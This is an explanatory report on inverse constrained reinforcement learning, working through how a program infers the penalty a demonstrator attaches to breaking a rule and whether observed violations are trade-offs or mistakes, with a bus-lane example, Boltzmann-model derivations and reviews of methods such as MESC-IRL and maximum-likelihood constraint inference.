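# Telling deliberate trade-offs from mistakes when inferring how much a rule violation costs

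## Demonstrations, rules and what a violation can mean

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a program works out what a task is for, or how to do it, by watching a demonstrator, who may be a person or another program. Researchers use it when they cannot easily write the goal or rules of a task as a formula. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the right distance between cars depends on traffic, speed and weather. Experienced drivers keep that distance without being able to state it, so a program might learn it from their driving. But drivers also break rules, sometimes because it is worth it to them and sometimes by mistake.

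The standard description of a task has only a few parts. A state is the situation at one moment: where the car is, how heavy the traffic is. An action is what the demonstrator does there. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, for instance one trip to work. A reward function gives every step a number, and the value of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, usually with later steps discounted:

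R(τ) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), with γ between 0 and 1.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy, a way of choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that explains it. The program generally compares candidate reward functions by their likelihood, the probability that the observed choices would have occurred if the candidate were the true reward function.

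Behaviour alone is rarely enough to identify the reward function. A driver who stays out of a bus lane may respect the rule or dislike the potholes. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both, and that many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same data. Work on constraint inference therefore usually assumes that part of the goal, called the nominal reward, is known. The nominal reward might be "arrive quickly", and the program infers only the rule or the penalty for breaking it. Hugessen and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also give a practical motive, pointing out that imitation transfers poorly to new tasks and that, when expert data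 are imperfect, one may prefer to learn only the part that concerns safety.

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) defines the demonstrator's full reward as the nominal reward minus a penalty. This conveniently puts the penalty in the same units as the nominal reward, but the inferred penalty also includes whatever the nominal reward leaves out. If the driver finds it stressful to merge back out of the bus lane, and the program counts only minutes, the stress will look like respect for the law.

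### Ten violations in a hundred trips

A driver makes the same trip 100 times. Each time, the driver can take a legal route or save Δ = 2 minutes by using a bus lane closed to private cars. Let w be the driver's aversion to using the lane, also measured in minutes, which combines guilt, fear of a fine and respect for the rule. The program must estimate w from Δ and the 100 choices. The driver takes the legal route 90 times and the bus lane 10 times.

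It may be that w is under 2 minutes and taking the lane was worth it, or that w is well over 2 minutes and the driver made ten mistakes.

Nothing changes between trips, so a driver with a fixed penalty who never makes mistakes would commit 100 violations if w is under 2 and none if it is over 2. With a fixed penalty, both accounts therefore require some mistakes. If w is under 2, the mistakes are the 90 legal trips, which missed a saving, and if w is over 2, they are the 10 violations. A penalty that varies from day to day could produce both kinds of trip without mistakes. If the penalty is fixed, a w over 2 requires fewer mistakes, which makes it the better guess if all mistakes are equally easy to make.

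If the driver uses the lane with probability p on each trip, the probability of the observed sequence is p¹⁰(1 − p)⁹⁰, which is highest at p = 0.1. A hundred trips determine p fairly well, but inferring w from p also requires a noise model, which is an assumed probability of each choice given what the demonstrator values. In the most common one, the Boltzmann model, the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value, so errors that lose more value are rarer.

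The answer matters if the program then plans routes for this driver. When the lane would save 5 minutes, the program takes it if w = 1 but stays out if w = 10.

### What counts as an error

A violation counts as a deliberate trade-off when Δ is greater than w, and as an error when Δ is less than w. If taking the lane saves two minutes, a driver with w = 1.5 comes out half a minute ahead, while a driver with w = 6 ends up the equivalent of four minutes worse off by her own valuation. A traffic camera would record the same thing in both cases. Because the definition depends on the driver's own valuation, someone who cares nothing for the rule never commits an error, in this sense, by breaking it.

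The definition depends on values, not on what anyone was thinking. If the driver with w = 1.5 drifts into the lane while thinking about dinner, that still counts as a "deliberate" trade-off. This is odd but fairly harmless, whereas ignorance and regret cause more trouble.

Suppose a driver would accept a delay of up to 6 minutes to avoid knowingly using a bus lane, but she uses one because a tree hides the sign. With w = 6 and Δ = 2 this counts as an error, yet she weighed everything correctly given what she believed. Her mistake was not knowing that the lane was reserved for buses. One could even argue that w was zero on that trip, at least insofar as it reflects guilt, since guilt requires knowledge. The label matters for prediction because slips recur at some low rate, whereas a driver who has never seen the sign will use the lane on every trip until someone points it out, and then stop.

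Suppose a driver who is late breaks a rule to save 2 minutes and regrets it by the time he has parked. He valued keeping the rule at 1 minute when he broke it, but at 5 minutes the evening before and again an hour afterward. The violation is a trade-off if w is 1 and an error if w is 5. Statistics can't settle which figure to use, so someone has to decide whether w means his valuation at the moment of acting or his valuation on reflection. The momentary valuation is the useful one for a program that only predicts what the driver will do. For a program meant to help him, the reflective valuation seems better, though not in every case, since people in calm moments also claim to care about rules that they don't much care about.

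### Three meanings of "soft constraint"

A finite w makes the bus-lane rule a soft constraint. A hard constraint allows no violations, which is equivalent to an infinite w. However, researchers use "soft" in at least three senses, and ten violations would be interpreted differently under each.

Glazier and colleagues treat a violation as incurring a finite penalty. Each rule has its own penalty, and the agent tries to keep the total low. Their opening example is a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. A finite penalty and a ban can both fit the same demonstrations but imply different behavior in other settings. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path earns 10 and passes through a certain state, while a detour earns 9 and avoids that state. The expert always takes the detour. A ban on the state would explain this choice, but so would any penalty above 1, such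 as 1.5. If the detour earned only 8 in another setting and the shortest path still earned 10, the ban would still force the detour, but an agent facing a penalty of 1.5 would take the shortest path, because 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 is more than 8.

In the experiments of Glazier and colleagues, the rules were fairly close to outright bans. On their grids of 81 cells, a straight move cost 4 and a violation cost 50, so breaking a rule was worthwhile only if it saved more than twelve such moves. They scored their method mainly on how rarely it invented rules and how closely the resulting behaviour matched the demonstrations. Neither score directly tests whether the method recovered the violation cost of 50.

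Gaurav and colleagues treat a soft constraint as a budget. The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of some cost below a threshold. Their example is "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A hard constraint applies this limit to every trajectory, whereas a soft constraint applies it to the average, so some trajectories may exceed it. If the budget is 0.1 bus-lane trips per journey, the driver with 10 violations in 100 trips has complied fully, and there is no error to account for.

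Liu and colleagues rewrite the budget problem with a multiplier that penalizes the agent for each unit of cost. If every trip offers the same 2 minutes, the multiplier has to be exactly 2, because any other penalty would give the driver a reason to prefer one route. If the savings differ, a driver on a budget will use the allowance where the lane saves most, and the multiplier is the saving at which the allowance runs out. So a budget can look like a penalty in the data, even though the driver never assigned one.

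Gaurav and colleagues learn such constraints by alternating two steps. First, a planner finds the best policy under the current constraint. Then the program raises the cost of what the planner does, while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within the budget. The steps repeat until planner and demonstrator behave alike. In four small simulated tasks, this recovered the true constraint more accurately than two baseline methods; on one grid, the mean squared error was 0.04, compared with 0.21 and 0.25 for the baselines. But the method doesn't account for mistakes. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given suboptimal demonstrations, it would find some other constraint under which those demonstrations are optimal. If a driver entered the bus lane ten times by mistake, for example, the method would then infer a more lenient rule.

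Other methods are soft in the sense that the observer is uncertain whether a rule exists. *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, 2021) infers a probability distribution over possible constraints. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) starts from a range of candidate constraints and discards each one under which some demonstration would not be locally optimal, so a single slip can eliminate the true constraint. A slip can also defeat the hard-constraint method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), which can learn a rule only if every demonstration complies with it.

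Being 80% sure that a rule exists is different from knowing that the penalty for breaking it is 2 minutes. Glazier and colleagues come close to conflating the two when they convert penalties into probabilities. They pass the penalty w through an S-shaped curve, sigmoid((w − σ)/σ), where σ measures the spread of the rewards. With σ = 2 minutes, a penalty of 6 minutes gives a probability of 0.88 that the lane is off limits, and a penalty of half a minute gives 0.32. But a driver may know that the rule exists and still be willing to break it to save more than half a minute. The conversion is reasonable for comparing their method with hard-constraint methods, which is one of its intended uses, but it would be a poor way to learn about rules that people know and give little weight.

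### Errors and violations on real roads

Psychologists who study driving have made a similar distinction. In *Errors and violations on the roads*, Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) asked 520 drivers how often they committed various errors and violations. They found three groups of questions whose answers rose and fell together from driver to driver: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Violations declined with age, but errors did not. Men of all ages reported more violations than women. Women reported more harmless lapses, though Reason and colleagues allow that women may have been more honest about them. They concluded that violations need a social and motivational explanation, while errors come from the way a person processes information.

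Later surveys broadly agree, though not on the exact groups. Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995), in *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, obtained consistent results from over 1,600 drivers. *Aberrant driving behaviour* (1995), a Western Australian replication with 135 drivers, also produced three factors, but these were general errors, dangerous errors and dangerous violations. De Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015), in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, a review of research with the same questionnaire, prefer two factors, errors and violations. All these findings rely on drivers' self-reports, so the most useful result in the review may be the comparison with recorded vehicle speed, which correlated with violation scores (r = .24) but not with error scores (r = −.08).

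This is somewhat encouraging for inferring w, because it suggests that the two tendencies really do differ between people, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether a single trip down a bus lane was deliberate. "Violation" in this literature also implies intent. A driver can break a rule without intending to, and an intentional violation doesn't imply a gain greater than w, since a driver can intend something and regret it. The respondents also knew what they had meant to do, whereas an observer sees only the act. De Winter and colleagues describe a case where police records probably mislead. Recorded speeding falls with age, but recorded sign and signal violations stay about constant after 30, probably because older drivers often commit them unintentionally as their vision and divided attention decline.

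### Why the program needs a model of mistakes

A program that sees only a person's choices needs assumptions about how people err to tell deliberate trade-offs from mistakes. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano argues that more data will not remove the need for such assumptions. He considers it a wide-open problem to find even a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations.

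Christiano's reason is that accuracy, the usual test of a model, doesn't help here. A perfectly accurate model of a person yields a perfect imitation, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a program needs a model of error that specifies which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to throw out. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

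The bus lane is a small example of this. Every account that gives the driver a 10% chance of using the lane predicts the driver's choices equally well, and an imitator would use it on one trip in ten. But if the driver's w is fixed, that policy is wrong unless w is exactly 2 minutes, because the program should always take the lane when w is lower and never take it when w is higher.

Christiano concedes that a simple error model can be roughly right in narrow domains, such as driving from one point to another. A simple model is less likely to be adequate when the driver cares about rules as well as arrival times, because it must then distinguish a driver who cares little about a rule from one who breaks it through poor control of the car. He also doubts that specifying how people depart from their goals will be easier than modelling human behaviour completely. The error models he found in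 use were much simpler. Some add random noise to the observations, and others assume that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions.

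## How the Boltzmann model turns violations into a penalty

The Boltzmann model gives each option an exponential weight, and the probability of choosing the option is its share of the total:

P(i) = exp(βvᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βvⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the value of option i to the demonstrator, and the rationality coefficient β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0, all options are equally likely. As β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. If value is measured in minutes, β has units of 1/minute. With β = 1 per minute, an option worth one minute more than its rival is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and an option worth three minutes more is about 20 times as likely.

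The formula comes from the study of human choice. As the statistician Germán Rodríguez explains, R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the requirement that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. The economist Daniel McFadden later studied how to fit it to data on real choices. The formula can also be derived by assuming that a person adds a random amount to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. This gives the Boltzmann probabilities if the random amounts are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution.

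This second derivation doesn't specify what the random amount represents. It could be a misjudgement, or it could be something real that the observer can't see, such as a meeting that makes two minutes worth more today than yesterday. In the second case, the driver made no mistake. The formula is the same either way, so treating the randomness as error is an extra assumption.

Luce's requirement also has a well-known weakness, the red/blue bus problem. Suppose half of all commuters take the train, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take an otherwise identical blue bus. If the blue bus stops running, the formula keeps the odds of train to red bus at two to one, so it predicts that two thirds of commuters will take the train and a third will take the red bus. But nearly all the blue-bus passengers would switch to the red bus. The formula predicts poorly when some options are near copies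 of each other, which is common with routes through a city.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning took up the model in the 2000s. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied it to each action separately, while *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied it to whole paths. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gave a general form that covers demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, spoken instructions and the decision to switch a robot off. In each case a person picks from a set of options, and the probability of each option grows exponentially with β times the reward it leads to. The observer has to guess what the options were, since a driver who seems to have chosen between two routes may also have considered cycling. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong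 guess can make the inference worse.

### From a violation rate to a penalty

For the bus lane, set the value of the legal route to 0. The lane is then worth Δ − w, and the Boltzmann model gives the probability of a violation as

p = exp(β(Δ − w)) / (1 + exp(β(Δ − w))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ − w))).

The odds of a violation, p/(1 − p), equal exp(β(Δ − w)). Taking logarithms and solving for w gives

w = Δ + (1/β) · ln((1 − p)/p).

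The inferred penalty is the gain the driver turned down plus a correction for how often they turned it down. The coefficient β converts that frequency into minutes.

With 10 violations in 100 trips, (1 − p)/p is 9, and ln 9 is about 2.2. At Δ = 2, w is therefore about 6.4 minutes if β = 0.5, 4.2 minutes if β = 1 and 2.4 minutes if β = 5. At β = 1, the standard error of w from 100 trips is only about a third of a minute, so most of the uncertainty about w comes from not knowing β.

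All three estimates exceed 2 minutes, so all ten violations were errors. This holds for any positive β as long as the penalty and the gain are fixed and the driver takes the lane on fewer than half the trips. The value of β determines how bad the errors were. By the driver's own valuation, each violation left them 4.4 minutes worse off if β = 0.5, but less than half a minute worse off if β = 5.

Jeon and colleagues justify the model in a way that makes β easier to interpret. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose an observer knows only that a person falls short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many choice distributions satisfy that condition, and Jeon and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy, the one that adds the least information beyond the condition. The result is the Boltzmann model, with a β that falls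 as ε rises. Choosing β therefore amounts to choosing how much time the driver loses on average. For the driver with 10 violations, β = 0.5 corresponds to an average loss of 0.44 minutes per trip, β = 1 to 0.22 and β = 5 to 0.04.

By this argument, the Boltzmann model is a reasonable default for an observer who knows only ε, but people may not err this way. For example, an observer who also knew that drivers make mistakes mostly when they are tired would have information that the derivation doesn't use.

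As β goes to infinity, each choice becomes a strict condition on the reward. A legal trip means w is at least 2, and a violation means w is at most 2. A driver who does both must have w = 2, and the formula gives the same value because its correction shrinks to zero.

The correction is also zero when p = 0.5, because ln 1 = 0. A driver who takes the lane on half the trips must value both routes equally, however noisy the driver is, so w = Δ for every positive β. This is the only violation rate at which the observer doesn't need to know β. At higher rates, the correction is negative. With 90 violations in 100 trips and β = 1, w is −0.2 minutes, as though the driver slightly enjoyed breaking the rule. A program that doesn't allow negative penalties would return zero.

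With no violations, the formula gives no finite estimate of the penalty. If β = 1, the probability of 100 legal trips in a row is 0.16 for w = 6, 0.78 for w = 8 and 0.97 for w = 10, and it approaches 1 as w grows. The data rule out small penalties but can't distinguish a penalty of 10 minutes from an outright ban.

A prior, which is a probability distribution over w before seeing any trips, makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. If all penalties from 0 to 10 minutes are equally likely beforehand, the average penalty after 100 legal trips is about 8.3 minutes. If the range runs to 20, the average is 13.5. The estimate varies less under a prior that favours small penalties. With an exponential prior, the most probable penalty is 7.3 minutes if the prior mean is 2 minutes and 8.2 if it is 5. Ramachandran and Amir recommend priors of roughly this shape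 for tasks in which most states carry negligible reward, but it is less clear whether most rules carry a negligible penalty.

### Reading a single violation

Suppose the program has data from only one trip, on which the driver used the lane to save 2 minutes. The calculation below gives the probability that this was a deliberate trade-off. Like the other bus-lane figures, it is original to this report.

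Take a uniform prior on w from 0 to 10 minutes. Before the trip, the probability that w is below 2 is 0.20. After it, Bayes' rule gives

P(w < 2 | violation) = [ln(1 + e^(2β)) − ln 2] / [ln(1 + e^(2β)) − ln(1 + e^(−8β))].

If the lane saves 2 minutes and all penalties from 0 to 10 minutes are equally likely beforehand, then seeing the driver take the lane once makes the probability that the penalty is below 2 minutes about 0.30 for β = 0.2, 0.67 for β = 1 and 0.93 for β = 5. At β = 0.2, a driver with a penalty of 6 minutes would still take the lane on 31% of trips, so seeing it happen once rules out very little. At β = 1 that driver would take it on about 2% of trips, and at β = 5 practically never, so only low penalties plausibly explain the choice.

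The upper end of the prior matters less here than it did after 100 legal trips. Raising it from 10 to 100 minutes leaves the probability at 0.67 when β = 1, because a violation already makes large penalties unlikely. When β = 0.2, the probability drops from 0.30 to 0.24.

A single violation at β = 1 is probably deliberate, but ten violations in 100 trips are almost certainly errors because the other 90 trips were legal. Under the Boltzmann model, a driver with w below 2 would be more likely than not to take the lane on each trip, so 90 refusals from such a driver would be almost impossible. The program estimates w from everything the driver has done, then uses that estimate to label each violation as deliberate or an error.

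### Whole trips or one action at a time

A real trip involves many decisions, and there are two common ways to apply the Boltzmann model to them.

Ramachandran and Amir apply the Boltzmann model at every step. They measure an action's worth by its long-run value, Q*(s, a), which is the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability of the action is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where α corresponds to β and represents confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. They assume that the demonstrator's policy does not change over time, so they multiply the probabilities of the separate actions to get the probability of the whole demonstration. They also assume that the demonstrator always tries to maximise reward, and they explicitly exclude one who sometimes acts at random in order to explore.

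They tested the method on simulated demonstrators that were not designed to follow the exponential formula. One learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered the rewards substantially better than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. This is some evidence that the exponential form can still work when demonstrators depart mildly from it, although these demonstrators were near-optimal and the rewards did not involve rules that could be broken.

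Ziebart and colleagues apply the model to complete paths. They describe a path by its feature counts, such as how many miles of motorway and how many left turns it contains, and look for a distribution over paths whose average counts match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions do. They take the one with the highest entropy, which is

P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z,

where f is the vector of feature counts, θ the vector of reward weights and Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

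The two approaches can give different probabilities even when every option is equally good. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three paths of equal reward from A to B, two of which share their first step. Each path has probability 1/3 if the driver chooses among whole paths. If the driver chooses step by step, the separate path has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. These step-by-step probabilities change on the way back from B to A because the forks are in different places. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect because the location of the forks is unrelated to what the driver wants.

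Ziebart and colleagues compared the approaches on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. The most likely route under the path model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance on average, against 77.3% for the step-by-step model and 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. The path and step-by-step models differed more in the probabilities they assigned, with the path model giving a typical real route almost three times the probability that the step-by-step model did. Ziebart and colleagues also converted the learned weights into seconds, much as w is expressed in minutes here, and found, for instance, a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment on a route.

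However, a model that predicts routes better doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of the penalty. Suppose the driver can reach work by the bus lane or by any of ten equally quick legal streets, and uses the lane on 10% of trips. The path model compares the lane with each street separately. Each street gets 9% of trips on average and the lane gets 10%, so at β = 1 the penalty is 1.9 minutes, just under the gain of 2, and the violations count as deliberate trade-offs. In a step-by-step model whose first fork is "lane or no lane", the penalty is 4.2 minutes and the same violations count as errors. This is the red/blue bus problem again: if the ten streets are much the same to the driver, counting them separately overstates the driver's preference for the lane. The step-by-step model avoids that here, but only because its first fork happens to separate the lane from all the streets.

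The two models also differ when a violation lasts several steps. Suppose the lane is four blocks long, and each block saves half a minute and carries a penalty of w/4. The driver can leave after any block but can't rejoin. A program observes one trip, in which the driver stays in the lane for all four blocks. With β = 1 and the same uniform prior as before, the path model gives a probability of 0.67 that this was a deliberate trade-off, the same as when the lane was a single choice. The step-by-step model gives 0.77, because it treats the trip as four separate decisions, and a driver with a high penalty would have had to make four mistakes in a row.

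The better figure depends on where the noise comes from. If the driver reconsiders at every block, staying in the lane is evidence of intent, and the step-by-step model correctly counts it. If the driver entered the lane while distracted and stayed distracted, there was only one mistake, and the number of blocks should hardly matter. The step-by-step figure also depends on how finely the map divides the lane, which has nothing to do with the driver.

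Chance in the environment complicates the path model. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies the weight of each path by the probability of the random events along it. They acknowledged that this assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Suppose the lane saves 2 minutes, but a camera creates a 10% chance of a fine that the driver counts as 20 minutes. The program knows this, so w covers only guilt and respect for the rule. On average, the driver gains nothing by using the lane. But the approximation averages exp(value) instead of value, and since exp(−18) is almost zero, the fine has little effect on the result. At β = 1, the approximation values the lane the same as a certain gain of 1.9 minutes. If the driver uses the lane half the time, the approximation gives a w of 1.9 minutes when it should be 0.

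Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, remove this problem by requiring that each choice depend only on what the agent knows at the time. Their solution works backwards from the end of the task, like ordinary planning, but replaces the value of the best action with a "soft" maximum:

V(s) = r(s) + ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected V of the next state.

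The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Q takes into account the agent's future noise, whereas the similar formula of Ramachandran and Amir uses Q*, which is calculated as if the agent will behave perfectly from the next step on. In a deterministic environment, the causal model gives the same probabilities as the path model.

In a simulated helicopter task, the 2010 method learned a cost from five hovering flights by a controller whose actions were noisy. The best controller for the learned cost did at least as well on the true cost as the demonstration flights, and often better, whereas pure imitation would have reproduced their wobble. But the experimenters had added the noise to the actions themselves, so the demonstrations suited a model of noisy choice.

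### Learning penalties with MESC-IRL

Max entropy inverse soft-constraint learning (MESC-IRL) builds on these models. It first appeared in Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*.

The program starts with a known nominal reward and a model of the environment. It describes each move on a grid by 92 features: 81 for the cells, 8 for movement directions and 3 for cell colours. The unknown part, the residual reward, is a list of penalties, one for each feature. The program searches for the penalties that make the demonstrations most probable under the maximum entropy model.

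Gradient ascent finds the penalties by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly in the direction that raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. For each feature, the gradient is the number of occurrences the current model predicts minus the number in the demonstrations. If the model predicts more violations than the demonstrator committed, the penalty goes up.

The bus lane example shows how this leads to the earlier formula. With β = 1 and w = 0, the model predicts 88 violations in 100 trips. The driver committed 10, so the program raises w. At w = 3 the model predicts 27, which is still too many. At w = 4.2 it predicts 10, the gradient is zero and the program stops. If the driver had committed none, the gradient would shrink but never reach zero, and the final penalty would depend on when the program stopped.

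MESC-IRL has no β. Ordinary maximum entropy learning doesn't need one because it learns the whole reward. Ziebart and colleagues note in their 2010 paper that the relative sizes of the action values control how random the policy is, so the program can represent a precise demonstrator by making all the weights larger. MESC-IRL can't scale the whole reward this way because it fixes the nominal part in advance. Glazier and colleagues present it as an advantage that the penalties are "automatically scaled to be compatible with the nominal rewards". The penalties and nominal rewards are in the same units, but those units now determine how much error the model predicts.

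Leaving out β sets it to 1 per unit of nominal reward, so the inferred penalty depends on the unit. If the driver's reward is in minutes, β is 1 per minute, and 10 violations in 100 trips give a penalty of 4.2 minutes. If it is in seconds, β is 1 per second, the gain is 120 seconds, and the same behavior gives a penalty of 122.2 seconds, or 2.04 minutes. On the grids of Glazier and colleagues, where a straight move lowers the reward by 4, a path with one wasted move is about 55 times less likely than the same path without it, so using the model means assuming a careful demonstrator.

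The environment causes some departures from the demonstrator's plan. In the grid worlds, each action has a 10% chance of failing, in which case the agent moves randomly. MESC-IRL treats these failures as part of the environment, including them in the known probability of ending up in each cell. An agent might make eight moves, each past one forbidden cell. If all eight directions are equally likely after a failure, it will land in a forbidden cell on about 10% of trips without choosing to. A program that ignored failures would count those as violations and infer too low a penalty.

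The correction works because the program has the exact failure rate. An observer doesn't know how often a driver's attention lapses. Even with that rate, MESC-IRL would have to treat a lapse as a choice, because the lapse is part of the driver's own behavior.

Glazier and colleagues know that people are not noisy maximisers. After learning the penalties, their agent chooses actions using multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model in which attention jumps between considerations while preferences build up. The theory can reproduce the compromise effect, people's tendency to favour a middle option over two extremes, which a weighted average of a rule-following and a rule-ignoring policy cannot. But they still use the Boltzmann model to infer the penalties from the demonstrations.

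### What the grid tests measure

For the main tests of soft constraints, Glazier and colleagues generated random grids with the start and goal at least eight moves apart. They picked six blue cells, six green cells and six individually penalised cells, and set every penalty to −50. They gave the program ten sets of up to 100 demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the program inferred fewer false constraints, missed fewer real ones and produced behaviour closer to the demonstrations.

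The count of missed constraints comes closest to measuring the size of the penalties, but it compares probabilities from the S-shaped curve rather than the penalties themselves. A constraint counts as missed only if its estimated probability is below the true one by more than a threshold. The threshold that worked best was 0.2. If the spread of rewards σ in the curve is 10, a true penalty of 50 has a probability of 0.98, and any estimate above about 23 passes. Even an estimate of 500 passes, so the count measures whether the program detected the constraint.

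In their 2022 paper, Glazier and colleagues stopped counting missed constraints. They explain that a forbidden cell in a far corner doesn't affect the demonstrations if no sensible path goes near it, so missing it is weak evidence of how well the method works. They also tested whether the learned penalties transfer. The program learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then used them as a starting point on a new grid with 50 more. Over 50 repetitions, it learned faster and earned more reward than a program that started from scratch. The penalties were therefore useful on a new grid, but where breaking a rule is almost never worthwhile, a penalty mainly has to be large to be useful.

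Similarity to the demonstrations is no better as a test of the penalty's size. If crossing a forbidden cell would save two straight moves, worth 8, then under the model a penalty of 20 makes the shortcut about 160,000 times less likely than the detour. A penalty of 50 makes it less likely by a further factor of e³⁰. With either penalty, a hundred demonstrations will almost certainly contain no deliberate shortcut.

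The action failures do give some evidence of the penalty's size, because an agent that might stumble has more reason to keep its distance from forbidden cells when the penalty is larger. Eight moves past forbidden cells carry an expected penalty of 5 if the penalty is 50, which justifies a detour of one extra move, but only 2 if the penalty is 20, which does not. The causal model of 2010 could be used to infer the penalty from such detours. The approximation of 2008 mostly could not, because it gives too little weight to rare, severe outcomes. Glazier and colleagues cite both models but print the path formula of 2008.

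The tests also include few mistakes, perhaps none. In the part of the 2021 paper that compares ways of acting on the learned penalties, the demonstrations come from an optimal policy, so every entry into a forbidden cell was either worth the penalty or caused by randomness in the environment. Testing whether the method can tell trade-offs from errors would require demonstrators who sometimes choose badly, and violations whose gains are sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the true penalty.

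## Slips, bounded errors and penalties that vary

Under the Boltzmann model any violation can happen, though costly ones are rare. Methods that infer hard constraints assume instead that violations never happen. A clear example is the method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry. It takes the path model of Ziebart and colleagues and multiplies it by a factor that is 1 for trajectories that obey the constraints and 0 for all others:

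P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) · 1_C(τ) / Z(C)

Here R(τ) is the nominal reward, C is the set of constraints, 1_C(τ) is the factor, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over every trajectory that C allows. R and the demonstrations are given, so the program can only change C. Adding a constraint removes some trajectories, which shrinks Z(C) and makes each remaining trajectory more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the trajectories with the highest total probability without removing any that the demonstrator took.

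With β = 1 and a bus lane that saves 2 minutes, the model predicts that a driver under no rule will use the lane on 88% of trips. A ban makes the legal route certain, so each legal trip becomes 8.4 times as probable. After 100 legal trips, the evidence for a ban is overwhelming. But if the driver takes the legal route 99 times and the lane once, that one trip has a probability of zero under the ban, and so does the whole record. The program must then infer that there is no rule, even though the probability of 99 legal trips from a driver who only wants to save time is below 10⁻⁹¹.

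Scobee and Sastry write that "all provided demonstrations must perfectly respect a constraint" for the program to learn it. Otherwise, the program may learn a less restrictive set of constraints. For example, if each of the lane's four blocks is a separate candidate and the driver once strayed into the last one, the program can still forbid the first three.

The program also needs a limit on what counts as a constraint. If it could forbid any combination of states and actions, the most probable answer would be to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider constraints on a single state, action or feature and add them one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. Suppose 50% of expected trips use the bus lane, 30% cut through a hospital car park, and 15% do both. If the driver avoids both, the program forbids the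 lane first. Forbidding the car park then removes only the 15% of expected trips that cut through it without using the lane.

This greedy search may miss the best combination of constraints, but after two steps it has deleted at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would delete. With more steps, the guaranteed share falls but stays above about 63%. The search stops when adding another constraint barely improves the match between the predicted and demonstrated trajectories.

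In a test where 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, the method found the obstacle but also inferred three forbidden cells that weren't there. The test is a favourable case for the method because people rarely walk into obstacles, whereas drivers do stray into bus lanes. Scobee and Sastry suggest that future work relax the condition to handle data that nobody has sorted into successes and failures.

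### Training on demonstrations that break the rule

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of violations in the demonstrations. In one task, a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for the distance it covers. The robot moves backward more easily than forward, and the rule forbids it to go back beyond a certain point. They trained an expert that knew the rule, then inserted random actions while recording it, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation.

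They compared four algorithms. Generative adversarial constraint learning (GACL) learns to tell permitted steps from forbidden ones and severely penalises the forbidden ones in the reward. Binary classifier constraint learning (BC2L) also learns to separate the expert's behaviour from other behaviour, but passes the result to a planner as a constraint. Maximum entropy constraint learning (MECL) extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to continuous movement. Variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), which Liu and colleagues introduced, learns a probability distribution over constraints.

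As more demonstrations contained violations, the resulting robots broke the rule more often and collected less reward before doing so. The performance of GACL and BC2L fell most. MECL was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply when 80% of demonstrations contained violations. Its robustness doesn't mean that it learned the rule well. When Liu and colleagues trained it on clean demonstrations for the same task, the robot still broke the rule in 40% of test runs, compared with 47% for BC2L and none for GACL or VICRL.

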